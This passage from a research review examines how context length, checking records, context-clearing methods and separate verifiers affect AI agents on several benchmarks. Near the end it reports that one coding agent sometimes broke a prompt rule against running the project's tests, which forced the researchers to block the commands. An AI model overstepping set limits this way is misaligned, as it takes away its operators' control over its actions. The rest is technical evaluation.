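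Anthropic's published results come from a different test, GraphWalks, in which the model receives a large network of linked points and must trace which points it can reach from a given start. Agentpedia, a website that covers AI models, reports scores from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 on networks of 256,000 tokens and 79.4 on networks of a million. The older Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. A longer input also contains a larger network, which Chroma points out is a harder problem, so these declines don't isolate the effect of length.

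Neither test involves writing an answer from many sources, so even Astra's perfect score doesn't rule out the kind of loss that Du and colleagues found. But GPT-4o, a much older model, had only small losses, which suggests that strong models are less affected.

### Agents with more to read

Agent benchmarks are closer to real checking, because the model gathers the text itself and must act on it. In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) adapted 15 office-style tasks so that they could add material for the agent to work through without changing the instructions. In one task, the agent collects final-exam details from course pages and emails and enters them in a spreadsheet. They varied the number of courses, announcements and emails so that an agent would need to read between 8,000 and 256,000 tokens. They ran each task five times at each of seven sizes.

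| Model | Context window | 8,000 tokens to read | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Opus | 200,000 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Medium | 400,000 | 72.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 1,050,000 | 64.0% | 40.0% | 36.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 130,000 | 78.7% | 61.3% | 45.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |

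Overflow explains some of the decline. When a run outgrew the window, the software dropped the oldest text, and the agent had to repeat searches to recover it. Zeng and colleagues note that this affected Claude and DeepSeek in particular. But it can't explain Gemini's decline. With 128,000 tokens to read, Gemini's runs averaged 101,000 tokens, less than a tenth of its window, yet its success rate was a third of what it had been at the smallest size.

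That average is also less than the amount of text the task required, which suggests that Gemini often stopped before it had read everything. Zeng and colleagues found the same pattern in other models, where the number of tool calls stopped rising beyond about 96,000 tokens even though there was more to look through. In one run, an agent searching a shop's catalog fetched the first 100 of more than 200 products, found no match and reported that there was none. If long contexts make agents stop early, they may also make agents skip later checks.

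Other failures look more like crowding. One agent read an instruction to keep a file's column names, then wrote the results under different names. Another found the correct vibration reading for a machine, 1.61, and later recorded it as 2.46. An agent could lose the result of a sound check in the same way. Zeng and colleagues tried the most direct treatment for crowding, deleting old tool output from the context, in three models, and it raised success by less than three points.

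LOCA-bench doesn't separate context length from the amount of work. The agent has to match and enter more exams for a student with twelve courses than for one with three, and a single wrong entry fails the task. Success would therefore fall as the number of courses rose, even if the agent's accuracy on each entry stayed the same.

*AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the total length constant and changed how the text was arranged. Models answered questions about generated logs of a guessing game, in which a player uses search tools and feedback on its guesses to identify a hidden item. In one version, the tools return short, filtered lists, and the log runs to hundreds of turns. In the other, they return long, unfiltered lists, and the log has far fewer turns.

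With logs of 128,000 tokens, GPT-4.1's accuracy on questions about the tool output fell from 36.0% with short lists to 25.3% with long ones. On questions about the feedback on guesses, its accuracy rose from 47.3% with short lists to 68.2% with long ones. Fang and colleagues explain both results by the amount of text a model must go through to assemble the evidence for one answer. For questions about tool output, the long lists raised this amount from about 3,000 tokens to 11,400. For questions about the feedback, they lowered it from about 2,000 to 540, because the game had fewer turns.

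Total length was the same in every case, so it can't be the whole explanation. For the lighthouse agent, the result suggests that a 25,000-token page is most harmful when the answer is somewhere inside it. If the page is irrelevant, skipping one large block may be easier than keeping track of the same amount of text spread over dozens of small checks. However, GPT-4.1 is an old model, and it was reading a finished log rather than playing the game.

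*The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines very long tool outputs in more realistic conditions. Its benchmark, Toolathlon, has 108 tasks across 32 applications, such as email, online shops and databases. Depending on the model, 15% to 35% of runs included an overlong output, such as the full code of a web page or every record in a database. Most models succeeded less often in those runs, but a few did about as well as in other runs. The tasks were often logically simple, such as comparing prices, so difficult reasoning probably didn't cause the drop.

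This comparison is observational. Runs with overlong outputs involved different tasks from runs without them, and an agent that is already confused may be more likely to request a whole database. The benchmark's software also cut each output at 100,000 characters, about 25,000 tokens, and the agent had to page or search through the rest. An overlong output could therefore make the agent miss information and take extra steps, as well as use up context space.

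### Steps instead of tokens

Mittal (2026) argues in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* that the number of steps, rather than context length, causes the decline. The study covers 10,664 runs with nine models on four kinds of artificial task. In three, the model receives a series of operations and reports the result after updating account balances, following a variable through assignments, or editing a short string of text. In the fourth, the agent uses a tool to follow a hidden chain of links, inspecting one point at a time.

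For the first three kinds of task, Mittal compared three ways of presenting the same operations. In the natural version, the operations arrive one per turn and the model keeps the full history. In the shortened version, they also arrive one per turn, but the model keeps only a carried-over state and the most recent part of the history. In the third version, they all arrive in a single turn. As the number of operations grew, performance declined faster in the shortened version, whereas it should have declined more slowly if a long context were the problem.

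Mittal reports the decline as a slope, which is the change in the log odds of success each time the number of steps doubles. The slope was −0.44 in the natural version, −0.69 in the shortened version and −0.40 in the single-turn version, where everything arrived at once. Each doubling therefore multiplies the odds of success by 0.64 in the natural version and halves them in the shortened version. A model that succeeds 90% of the time with two steps would succeed about 61% of the time with 32 steps at the first rate, and 36% at the second. The difference between these two slopes is very unlikely to be due to chance. The natural and single-turn slopes were statistically indistinguishable.

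The result is good evidence against careless shortening, but it doesn't show that length is harmless. The shortened version removed some of the model's own earlier reasoning, as Mittal acknowledges, and a model tracking several balances may need that reasoning. The loss of useful material could have outweighed any benefit from the shorter context. A fairer test would delete only text the task no longer needed.

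The single-turn version doesn't show whether length alone lowers quality either. Even without the back-and-forth of a conversation, 32 operations take more text than two, so length and step count rise together. Du and colleagues added text while keeping the number of operations the same, but none of the three versions does this. Even the longest of these tasks had only 32 brief operations, so the inputs were probably short compared with those in agent runs and would not have revealed crowding that starts at tens of thousands of tokens.

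The choice of models further limits the conclusion. All are small or old by the standards of late 2026, including Llama-3.2-1B, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and the strongest, DeepSeek-V3. The largest declines came in the chain-following task, where DeepSeek-V3 fell from 100% at four steps to 27% at sixteen. But Mittal didn't try the shortened version on that task, so the comparison doesn't explain why the agents failed there.

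Parts of the paper are inconsistent. The text describes eight of the nine models as at or near the maximum on the two-step chain task, but the results table shows seven, with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite at 20% and Llama-3.2-1B at zero. The paper also projects a 42% success rate on eight-step tasks from an average reliability of 0.61 per step, but 0.61^8 is about 2%. Averaging separate projections for each model could give a higher figure, but the paper describes using the average reliability.

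Despite these problems, the evidence still supports the idea that errors accumulate over dependent steps. The r^H formula fitted better than two alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In long runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, and a model that had made one error rarely recovered. A growing context could cause such a decline, but so could early errors that spoil every later step. If early errors are the cause, a reliable check partway through a run is valuable because it stops an error before later steps depend on it. Mittal recommends such checks wherever they are trustworthy and need few resources.

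In more realistic tasks, difficulty doesn't always rise with the number of turns. Li, Zhao and colleagues sorted the Toolathlon tasks into three groups by average number of turns. The group with the fewest turns was generally the easiest, but the other two didn't differ significantly in difficulty. Claude-4.5-Sonnet and GPT-5 even did better on the longest tasks than on the middle group.

### A checking record against neutral filler

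None of these studies compares a checking record with neutral filler of the same length. Du and colleagues compared essays with blank space, and Chroma compared distractors with unrelated text. Neither used material an agent had gathered while checking or asked a model to revise a draft. The agent benchmarks contain realistic tool output but no neutral version of it.

Such an experiment could be based on the lighthouse run. Researchers would have the model revise a correct draft under three conditions: with nothing added to the context, with 38,500 tokens of unrelated text, and with a real record of the same length in which every check confirmed the draft. In each condition the model should leave the facts unchanged and takes only one step, so wrong verdicts and extra steps couldn't affect the result. Any harm from the unrelated text would be due to length, and any further harm from the real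 record would be due to its content. Repeating the user's question just before the revision would show how much of the harm came from the question being so far back in the context.

The experiment would have to use current models. Du and colleagues' results suggest that unrelated text would probably lower the quality of Llama-3.1-8B's answers substantially. For a model that retrieves as well as GPT-6 Astra, the loss could be close to zero at this length, and testing with the real record would then be more informative.

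## Whether clearing the record or checking elsewhere removes the cost

If a checking record harms an answer by crowding the context, removing the record should restore the answer's quality. Developers can delete or condense old material during the run, or run each check in a separate context and return only the verdict. Both methods often raise scores, but neither isolates the effect of crowding, because each changes more than the amount of text.

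### How clearing works

Masking removes old tool output but keeps all of the agent's reasoning and actions. In the version that Lindenbauer and colleagues tested on a coding agent, the software keeps the tool output from the last M turns and replaces older output with a placeholder, such as a note that eight lines are missing. This shrinks the context a lot because most of each turn is tool output, but the context still grows as reasoning and actions accumulate.

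Summarizing replaces whole turns with a shorter account written by a model. In the same study, once 31 turns have built up, the software has a model summarize the oldest 21 and leaves the latest ten unchanged. Each later summary covers the previous one as well as the new turns, which keeps the context from growing indefinitely. But a detail from early in the run drops out of the context if any summary omits it.

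Discarding all tool history is more drastic. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes software that deletes every earlier tool call and its result once a run has used 80% of the context window. *QuarkMedSearch* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method in a search agent for Chinese medical questions, keeping only the original question and a minimal task description. The agent starts again with no memory of what it tried, so it may repeat a failed search. It also loses the verdict of every check it has made.

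Windowing keeps a fixed number of recent tool results. *LEXIHORIZON* (Nong, Wen and Liu, 2026) keeps the latest five and leaves the agent's reasoning and tool requests in place, so its method is a form of masking. *Less Context, Better Agents* (Lodha, Pahlavikhah Varnosfaderani and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the latest five, but deletes each older request together with its result, so the agent may have no sign that it ever made the request. One version of the software adds a short summary to make up for this.

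| Method | What the software deletes | What the agent can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Tool output older than a set number of turns | Evidence it did not copy into its reasoning |
| Summarizing | Whole turns, which a summary replaces | Details the summary omits or gets wrong |
| Discarding all tool history | Every tool call and result so far | All evidence and verdicts, and the memory of failed searches |
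| Windowing | All but the latest few tool results, sometimes with the requests | Older evidence, and sometimes the fact that it made a request |

These methods delete old text whether or not it comes from checks, and an agent's checks are often the newest text it has. By the time the lighthouse agent revises its draft, it has received eight tool results from its research and seven from its checks. Keeping only the five latest results would preserve those from the checks of the number and the cause, including the 25,000-token page, but delete the six pages the agent used to write its draft. The context would shrink from 62,500 tokens to about 45,000, and three-quarters of what remained would be the record of its checks. Discarding text only once a 128,000-token window is 80% full would have no effect, because the run never gets that long.

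### Extra room, extra steps or less distraction

On BrowseComp, DeepSeek's model answered 51.4% of questions correctly without context management, 60.2% with summarizing and 67.6% when the software discarded all tool history. The crowding explanation can't account for all of the 16.2-point gain from discarding the history, because *DeepSeek-V3.2* also reports that more than 20% of the runs exceeded the window. The gain therefore combines the effects of rescuing runs that would have overflowed, giving the agent extra steps to keep searching, and reducing distraction from old text.

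Whether overflow alone could explain the 16.2-point gain depends on how many runs overflowed. This calculation assumes that every overflowing run scored zero and that clearing changed nothing in the other runs. If a quarter of the runs overflowed, the agent must have answered about 69% of the remaining questions correctly. To produce the gain, it would need to answer about 65% of the questions whose runs had overflowed correctly, which is possible. If only 20% overflowed, it would need to answer 81% of those questions correctly, compared with 64% of the others. That is unlikely, since questions that lead to very long runs are probably harder. Some of the gain would then have to come from runs that would have finished with 80% to 100% of the window full, which clearing also affects. The published figures aren't enough to tell which case is right.

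DeepSeek's researchers attribute the gain mainly to the extra steps. With summarizing, runs averaged 364 steps. They also tried a baseline that uses extra computation without clearing anything. The model attempts each question several times independently, and the software picks the attempt with the fewest steps. This baseline did about as well as discarding all tool history but used many more steps.

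The baseline suggests that fresh attempts alone can produce most or all of the gain. Discarding everything also gives the agent a fresh attempt, and it saves steps because the agent starts again only if the first attempt has run long. Fresh attempts can explain that saving without any benefit from reduced crowding. However, context still has some effect on the baseline, because each attempt begins with an empty context and choosing the one with the fewest steps favors attempts that stayed short.

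Discarding also beat summarizing by 7.4 points, even though a summary preserves more of what the agent has learned. Lin and colleagues suggest that an agent often overflows its context because it chose a poor search plan early and kept following it, and that a reset lets it choose again. A summary could carry the poor plan forward. If they are right, the benefit comes from dropping the plan, and a short context that still contained it would not have helped.

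Their own results have the same confound. Discarding raised the medical agent's score on the English BrowseComp from 47.03% to 57.61%, a gain of 10.58 points, and on a Chinese version from 57.55% to 67.13%, a gain of 9.58. Without discarding, the agent finished only 63.5% of the English questions and 72.5% of the Chinese ones within its limits on context and tool calls. Discarding could produce the full gains by turning about 29% of the unfinished English runs, and 35% of the Chinese ones, from wrong to right. Those success rates are modest, so both gains could come entirely from helping unfinished runs, with no improvement in runs that already fit within the limits.

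### Clearing a context that still has room

Overflow matters less in the experiments by Nong and colleagues, who trained two versions of a small search model, Qwen3.5-9B, with a limit of 128,000 tokens and tested them on three search benchmarks. One version kept only five tool results at a time, and the other kept every result.

| | All results kept | Latest five results kept |
|---|---|---|
| Average tool calls per run | 29.5 | 54.9 |
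| Average context at the end of a run | 51,255 tokens | 19,303 tokens |
| 95th percentile of that context | 120,819 tokens | 28,325 tokens |
| Runs that gave a valid answer | 96.0% | 99.9% |
| Accuracy on XBench-DeepSearch | 49.6% | 59.8% |
| Accuracy on WebWalkerQA | 30.0% | 35.9% |
| Accuracy on BrowseComp-ZH | 31.6% | 38.5% |

The share of valid answers rose by only 3.9 points, less than accuracy did on any of the benchmarks. Most of the accuracy gain therefore probably came from better answers rather than from more runs producing a valid answer. Nong and colleagues conclude that old search results had been interfering with the agent's current search. The agent with the window also made almost twice as many tool calls, yet ended with less than half as much text in its context.

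But the two agents differed in their training as well as in what they could read during the test. The reward for the version that kept every result barely rose during training, and that version ended up scoring lower than the original model, which had scored 51.1%, 32.0% and 36.4% on the same benchmarks. Much of the difference in the table may therefore reflect a failed training run. Testing one trained model with the window on and off would show how much of the benefit comes from having less text during use, although the extra tool calls could still be a cause.

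Lindenbauer and colleagues come closer to this comparison because they changed only the software around already trained models. They ran five model configurations on SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 250 turns.

| Model | Context window | No clearing | Masking | Summarizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 122,000 | 17.0% | 15.0% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning | 122,000 | 23.0% | 24.6% | 24.8% |
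| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 256,000 | 53.4% | 54.8% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 million | 32.8% | 35.6% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning | 1 million | 40.4% | 36.4% | 31.4% |

Masking cut the cost per task by more than half in four of the five configurations, and summarizing cut it by 41% to 55% in the same four. Success rates changed much less. Only two of the ten changes in the table are statistically significant, and both are drops for Gemini with extended reasoning, of 4 and 9 points. These two results contradict the paper's conclusion that clearing doesn't significantly reduce success.

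The Gemini results matter most for the crowding explanation, because a million-token window makes overflow unlikely. If a full record of old files and test logs did serious harm, deleting it should have clearly helped. Deleting it raised Gemini's success rate by about 3 points without extended reasoning, which could be chance, and lowered it with extended reasoning. Crowding could still do moderate harm, because each success rate has a margin of error of about 4 points, and losing useful evidence could have hidden a benefit from having less text. Newer models generally handle long contexts better than these 2025 models, so clearing the record might help them even less. Zeng and colleagues also found only a small gain, less than three points, from deleting old tool output.

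### Old text that has become wrong

Lodha and colleagues found a much larger benefit in a different kind of work. Their agent, running on GPT-5, had to split 50 hotel bills into separate charges in Microsoft's accounting software. It succeeded only if it entered every charge and the remaining balance was exactly zero. Every action returned a new description of the on-screen form, often thousands of tokens long. The researchers ran all 50 bills five times with each method, with a second model available to answer the agent's questions.

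The agent completed 71.0% of the bills with its full history, 79.0% with only the five latest tool results, and 91.6% when a short summary of recently deleted material was added to those results. Both shorter versions used less than 40% as many tokens as the full history. The researchers also sorted the failures by cause, which helps show how the old text did harm. Each column below covers 250 attempts.

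| Cause of failure | Full history | Latest five results | Latest five results and a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted on an outdated description of the form | 34 | 6 | 4 |
| Stopped too early | 9 | 18 | 3 |
| Duplicated a repeated charge or left it out | 12 | 11 | 5 |
| Chose the wrong category | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Other | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| Total | 73 | 53 | 21 |

With the full history, the most common failure was acting on a form description that an earlier action had made obsolete. Deleting old results removed most of these failures but doubled the number of times the agent stopped too early, because it no longer had a record of how much of the bill it had finished. The short summary of its actions restored that record with only 3.4% more tokens, so the agent did not need the full text of what it had seen.

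This is good evidence that a record can harm work even when it fits in the window, since overflow doesn't appear among the causes of failure. But the harm came from text that was once true and had become false, which distracts more than a confirmed fact does. A checking record can also contain such text. If a coding agent runs a test, repairs the fault and runs the test again, the outdated first result stays in its context. The lighthouse agent's pages don't change as it works, so it would probably gain less from deleting them.

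The size of the benefit is also uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly, at 65.1–76.3% for the full history and 73.5–83.6% for the five latest results. The further gain from adding a summary is clearer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, also tested, completed 88.0% without any clearing, 92.0% with recent results only and 94.5% with a summary, so a model that already manages the task well has less to gain. The paper's token counts are also inconsistent. The total for the full-history version is about 30,000 tokens per bill, but the paper describes histories of 50,000 to 150,000 tokens for a complex bill.

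### When clearing removes too much

Clearing can also delete material the agent still needs, which may be why models did worse with a shortened history in Mittal's experiment. An extreme case occurred in one training campaign for *T1*, the command-line agent. The developers set a context budget that did not match the length of the summaries they requested, and 98.3% of full-summary attempts failed. The software then used a short fragment of the history instead. According to *T1*, agents repeated completed work, the average run grew from 22 turns to 30, and more runs reached their time limits.

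This configuration error shows how lost history can look like excessive checking, though it doesn't show that summarizing normally fails. An agent with no record of having run a test will run it again, and someone who counts only its turns may conclude that it checks too much. *T1* warns that penalizing length in such a case wouldn't fix the memory failure.

Summaries that work can lengthen runs too. Lindenbauer and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 52 turns with summarizing, 50 with the full history and 44 with masking. For Qwen3-Coder, summarizing made runs 15% longer than the full history did. The researchers suggest that summaries obscure signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. For example, a list of seven failed tests might become a sentence about the agent still working on the fault, which keeps the result of the check but makes the failure much less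 obvious.

How much history an agent needs depends on its software as well as its task. Lindenbauer and colleagues got their best results in the coding agent SWE-agent by keeping ten turns of tool output. Performance dropped drastically when they used the same setting in another coding agent, OpenHands, and masking matched summarizing there only after they raised the setting to 58 turns. They suspect this is because SWE-agent removes attempts with syntax errors from the history, while OpenHands keeps them, so ten turns in OpenHands can hold much less useful material.

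Nong and colleagues measured the loss of evidence directly. They found 55 runs in which the window had deleted a tool result containing valid evidence for the answer, and had a model judge whether the agent had already written that evidence into its reasoning. The agent had done so in 44 of the 55 runs. The other 11 all had more than 40 tool calls, and they made up about a third of the runs in the sample that were that long. Runs of that length are not rare, since the average run with the window made 55 calls.

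An agent can reduce these losses by recording the result of each check in a note that makes sense without the page, rather than just writing "confirmed". A note that the 1950 staff list gives the number of keepers, with the name of the archive, would take perhaps 50 tokens and could replace two web pages. An agent can also combine masking with summarizing. Lindenbauer and colleagues tried masking first and summarizing only after many more turns had built up, with the full text still available to the model writing the summary. On 50 tasks, this cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summarizing alone, and solved slightly more tasks.

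### Checks that return only a verdict

If the check runs elsewhere, the agent doesn't have to decide what to delete. If the lighthouse agent sent its three claims to a separate verifier and received 50 tokens back for each, it would begin its revision with about 24,000 tokens in its context instead of 62,500. Total reading would fall much less, because the verifier would still have to read the web pages, along with its own copy of the instructions and the claims. But the agent would not have to reread the web pages at every later step.

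To measure how much of any improvement comes from the shorter context, an experimenter would have to keep the verdicts the same. The verifier could check the draft once, and the agent could then make two separate revisions of that draft, one with the full checking record in its context and one with only the verdicts. Published systems usually change the quality of the verdicts and the number of attempts along with the context length.

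*Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (Wan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepVerifier, a verifier that breaks a difficult check into small ones. The research runs it examines average 8.2 million tokens, too many for any model to read at once, so a first model writes a summary listing the sources the agent visited at each step and what it found there. The same model then compares the summary with a list of common failures, which the researchers compiled from 555 errors in earlier runs, and writes up to three questions about the weakest points, such as whether a particular source supports a particular claim. A second agent answers the questions by searching the web. A judge then reads the summary, the suspected errors, the questions and the answers, and rates the original answer from 1 to 4, with 1 or 2 counting as a rejection.

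Wan and colleagues tested the parts of this system on web research questions from GAIA. Their percentages correspond to 42 wrong answers and 48 right ones.

| Version of the verifier | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Small questions, answered with web searches | 30 of 42 | 10 of 48 |
| Web searches, but no small questions | 20 of 42 | 3 of 48 |
| No web searches | 6 of 42 | 0 of 48 |

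Splitting the check into small questions caught more errors but also rejected more right answers. Which version is better depends on how accurate the agent already is. If the agent is as likely to repair a rejected wrong answer as to spoil a rejected right one, the break-even formula implies that the full system helps until about 77% of the agent's answers are right, and the version without small questions helps until about 88%. The full system suited this agent, which was right about half the time. For a much stronger agent, the version without small questions could be safer.

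Wrong rejections undid some of the gains from checking when the agent could try again after each rejection, for up to ten rounds. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, accuracy on all of GAIA rose from about 52% to a peak of 60.1% in the fourth round, then slipped to about 59%. On XBench-DeepSearch, it rose from 41% to 47% after two rounds and ended at 44%. A shorter checking record would not have prevented these declines, because fewer wrong answers remained to fix in later rounds while the verifier still rejected some right ones.

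DeepVerifier's judge gives the agent a verdict and instructions for the next attempt, and suggests the correct answer if the searches have found it. The gains therefore come from a combination of better evidence, advice and additional attempts. They support the net-benefit explanation more directly than the crowding explanation.

In *LoHoSearch*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating the benefit of clearing from the benefit of checking. They built 544 search questions that are harder than those in BrowseComp and tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on both sets with a 200,000-token context window. The software cleared the context whenever a run had used 80% of the window. In some versions, a verification step also judged whether a proposed answer met every condition in the question before the agent could submit it.

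| Method | BrowseComp | LoHoSearch |
|---|---|---|
| No clearing, no verification step | 58.84% | 10.02% |
| Summarizing | 63.90% | 11.31% |
| Discarding all tool history | 67.10% | 12.41% |
| Summarizing and verification | 67.81% | 15.35% |
| Discarding all tool history and verification | 72.87% | 16.82% |

The best combination gained 6.8 points on the harder questions, 2.4 from discarding and 4.4 from verification. On BrowseComp, discarding added more than verification (8.3 points compared with 5.8). In all four comparisons, verification added about 4 to 6 points to an agent that already had context management. An agent whose only problem was checking too much would not gain from another check. The verification step was short, came just before the agent committed to an answer, and tested that answer against conditions the user had stated.

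But a failed check presumably sends the agent back to search, so verification also gives the agent more steps. Zhao and colleagues ran the same model 16 times on each question and selected the answer in which it expressed the most confidence. That raised accuracy on LoHoSearch to 24.6%, compared with 16.82% from discarding and verification. At least one of the 16 runs contained the right answer for 38.3% of the questions. Extra attempts can therefore produce larger gains than either removing text or checking the answer. However, 16 full runs probably use far more compute than one run with resets and checks, so the result doesn't show that repeated sampling works better for the same amount of compute.

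*Marco DeepResearch* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a third system, which uses one small model as both agent and verifier. The agent can make up to 600 tool calls. If it reaches a step limit or fails to solve the question, the software deletes its tool history and reasoning, and the agent starts again from the original question. Whenever the agent proposes an answer, the model checks that answer separately. The agent can then continue searching and propose other answers. At the end, the model compares all the candidates and chooses one.

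Zhu and colleagues report that the system matches or comes close to several agents built on models almost four times as large. Those agents were also trained differently, and Zhu and colleagues had trained their own model on examples of verification, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate checking. Because the system compares candidates at the end, a right answer that the verifier wrongly rejects stays on the list and can still win. A simple cycle of rejection and revision lacks this protection.

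When a model verifies its own answer, a fresh context removes its commitment to its earlier reasoning, but not the gaps in its knowledge or the mistakes it tends to repeat. If it misreads a type of table while researching, it may misread the same table while checking. A web search can supply a missing fact but is less likely to correct a tendency to misread sources.

### What a separate verifier cannot see

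A verifier that receives only a question and an answer has no record of which sources the agent consulted or why it rejected some of them. Suppose the lighthouse agent found a page giving the number of keepers in 1960 and a staff list giving the number for 1950, and correctly used the list. A separate verifier wouldn't have the agent's context, which includes both sources, so it might find only the first page, overlook the date and reject the answer.

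Each system deals with this loss differently. DeepVerifier passes on a summary of the run, including the sources, and can reopen those sources. It therefore has a good chance of finding that a page doesn't support a claim, provided the summary mentions the claim. The verification step in *LoHoSearch* reads the question and the agent's most recent reasoning, which uses less text but makes it dependent on the agent's own account. If the agent misread a page much earlier and has since treated the error as settled, the recent reasoning may look consistent.

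Without web searches, DeepVerifier caught only 6 of the 42 wrong answers. Wan and colleagues found that it detected obvious failures, such as a tool that had stopped working, but accepted invented facts and confident claims from unreliable sources. A summary written by a mistaken agent, or by a model that accepts the agent's claims, can make a weak answer look well supported.

Giving the verifier more of the run does not always help. Without the small questions, Wan and colleagues' checking agent tended to solve the entire task again, which took much more work per verdict and made it vulnerable to the same reasoning errors as the original agent. The useful information seems to be which source supports each claim, what that source states, and which alternatives the agent considered. For the lighthouse answer, this could fit in a few hundred tokens.

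The reply also has to be informative. "The number is wrong" takes almost no space, but the agent won't know from it whether to change the number, the year or the source. It may guess, or search again and bring back all the text that the separate check kept out. A reply that names the 1950 staff list, quotes the relevant line and confirms the other two claims would take perhaps 150 tokens and give the agent a reason to leave those claims alone. Having a separate agent do the rewriting too would save little more space, and that agent would know even less about why the draft was written that way.

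## How well agents check their own work and what extra checks add

Most agents check their own work during the run, often with tests they wrote themselves, rather than using a separate verifier. Whether these checks are worth the space their results take up in the context depends on how many errors they catch and how well the agent would have done without them. Most of the evidence comes from command-line and coding agents, because an official grader can mark their work at any point.

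### Replaying the first complete solution

In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues ran ten models three times on each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. In each run, they identified the first complete solution, meaning the earliest one the agent could have submitted. They then replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the official grader on the result to find out whether the solution was right when the agent started checking it.

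In one task, the agent had to finish a proof that n + m = m + n in Coq, a language for computer-checked proofs. The grader would have rejected its first full proof. When the agent tried to compile that proof, it got an error message about one line. It rewrote that part, and the proof compiled. The researchers count this as an error the agent detected and repaired.

Three language models read the run records and voted on where the first solution appeared and what the first round of checks found. That round ends when the agent changes its solution. On 20 runs whose labels people had reviewed, these judges were right 77% to 87% of the time. The table shows six of the ten models and the average for all ten.

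| Model | First solution right | Final solution right | Wrong first solutions detected | Error signals that were correct | Passed solutions that were right | Detected errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 78.7% | 49.6% | 86.9% | 64.2% | 75.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 77.5% | 57.8% | 85.5% | 67.3% | 71.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.8% | 78.7% | 53.8% | 91.6% | 62.8% | 75.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6% | 77.2% | 48.9% | 89.3% | 55.8% | 67.9% |
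| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.0% | 56.9% | 63.4% | 92.9% | 54.1% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 26.6% | 69.8% | 98.7% | 29.8% | 23.7% |
| Average of ten | 31.93% | 57.34% | 61.43% | 92.65% | 51.52% | 49.36% |

The agents checked their work in 99.53% of the runs that reached a complete solution, but their checks were too lenient. They accepted nearly four in ten wrong solutions, along with 90.25% of right ones. In the graph-coloring experiment, by contrast, GPT-4 was too strict and rejected almost every right answer.

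The judges counted an error as "detected" if the output of a check contradicted a requirement of the task, even if the agent didn't notice. Some errors may therefore have gone unrepaired because the agent didn't notice them in the output. But the detection figure covers only the first round of checks, so it excludes any errors that agents found later.

The reliability of a pass or an error signal also depends on how often the first solution is right. On average, 68% of first solutions were wrong, so even random error signals would have been correct 68% of the time. Suppose a stronger agent gets 90% of its first solutions right, and its checks miss errors and raise false alarms at the same rates as these agents' checks. About 96% of the solutions it passed would be right, but only about 43% of its error signals would be correct, so it should look for a second piece of evidence before changing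 anything.

Stronger models detected a smaller share of their own errors, probably because the errors they still make are harder to spot, but they were much better at repairing the ones they found. Luo and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 between repair rate and final accuracy across the ten models. Part of this correlation comes from overlap between the two measures, since each successful repair also counts as a correct final solution.

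### How much of the later gain comes from checking

Accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 points between the first solution and the final one. That gain reflects everything the agent did after the first solution, including later tests and changes that no test had prompted, so it can't be attributed to checking alone.

Agents repaired an error detected in the first round of checks in roughly 18.5% of runs, averaged across models. This estimate multiplies each model's share of wrong first solutions by its detection rate and its repair rate. At least 7 of the 25.4 points gained must therefore have come from solutions in which the first round found no error. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, errors detected in the first round account for only about 20 of the 37 points gained.

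The study also has no control group of agents that could not check their work. An agent that expects to compile its proof has little reason to perfect it beforehand. Without a compiler, it might have worked more carefully and produced a better first solution. So the 25.4 points probably overstate what the agents would have lost without checks, although the figure also leaves out any benefit from checks made before the first complete solution.

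Luo and colleagues also don't give the break rate (the share of right first solutions that ended up wrong) for the ten agents, in either the main results or the appendix. They report how many runs went from right to wrong only for three smaller Qwen models, in an experiment on training agents to check better. After the training, fewer than 2% of all runs did. But only about 23% of first solutions were right, so the break rate could have been as high as 9%. At that break rate, and with these models' fix rate of a little over a third, the break-even formula implies that further work on a solution would stop raising accuracy once about 80% of first solutions were right.

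### Taking the tests away

*To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing control group for software repair. Three coding agents attempted the same 200 SWE-bench tasks under several rules. One rule let them run code without limit. Under another, the prompt told them not to run the project's tests or scripts, and the researchers left out the project's dependencies. The agents could still read all the code and run simple Python commands.

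| Agent and model | Solved without running the project | Solved with unlimited runs | Solved only without | Solved only with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 127 of 200 | 131 of 200 | 11 | 15 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 147 of 200 | 148 of 200 | 5 | 6 |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 20 of 200 | 20 of 200 | 8 | 8 |

Running code helped in 29 cases and hurt in 24, and none of the differences is statistically significant. Claude Code used 56% to 62% fewer tokens when it wasn't allowed to run the project, while Codex saved much less. Claude Code sometimes broke this rule and got a usable test result, so the researchers repeated 100 of the tasks with the test commands blocked. It solved 63 of them, compared with 67 when it could run anything. The samples are too small to rule out that running code improves results by a few percentage points.

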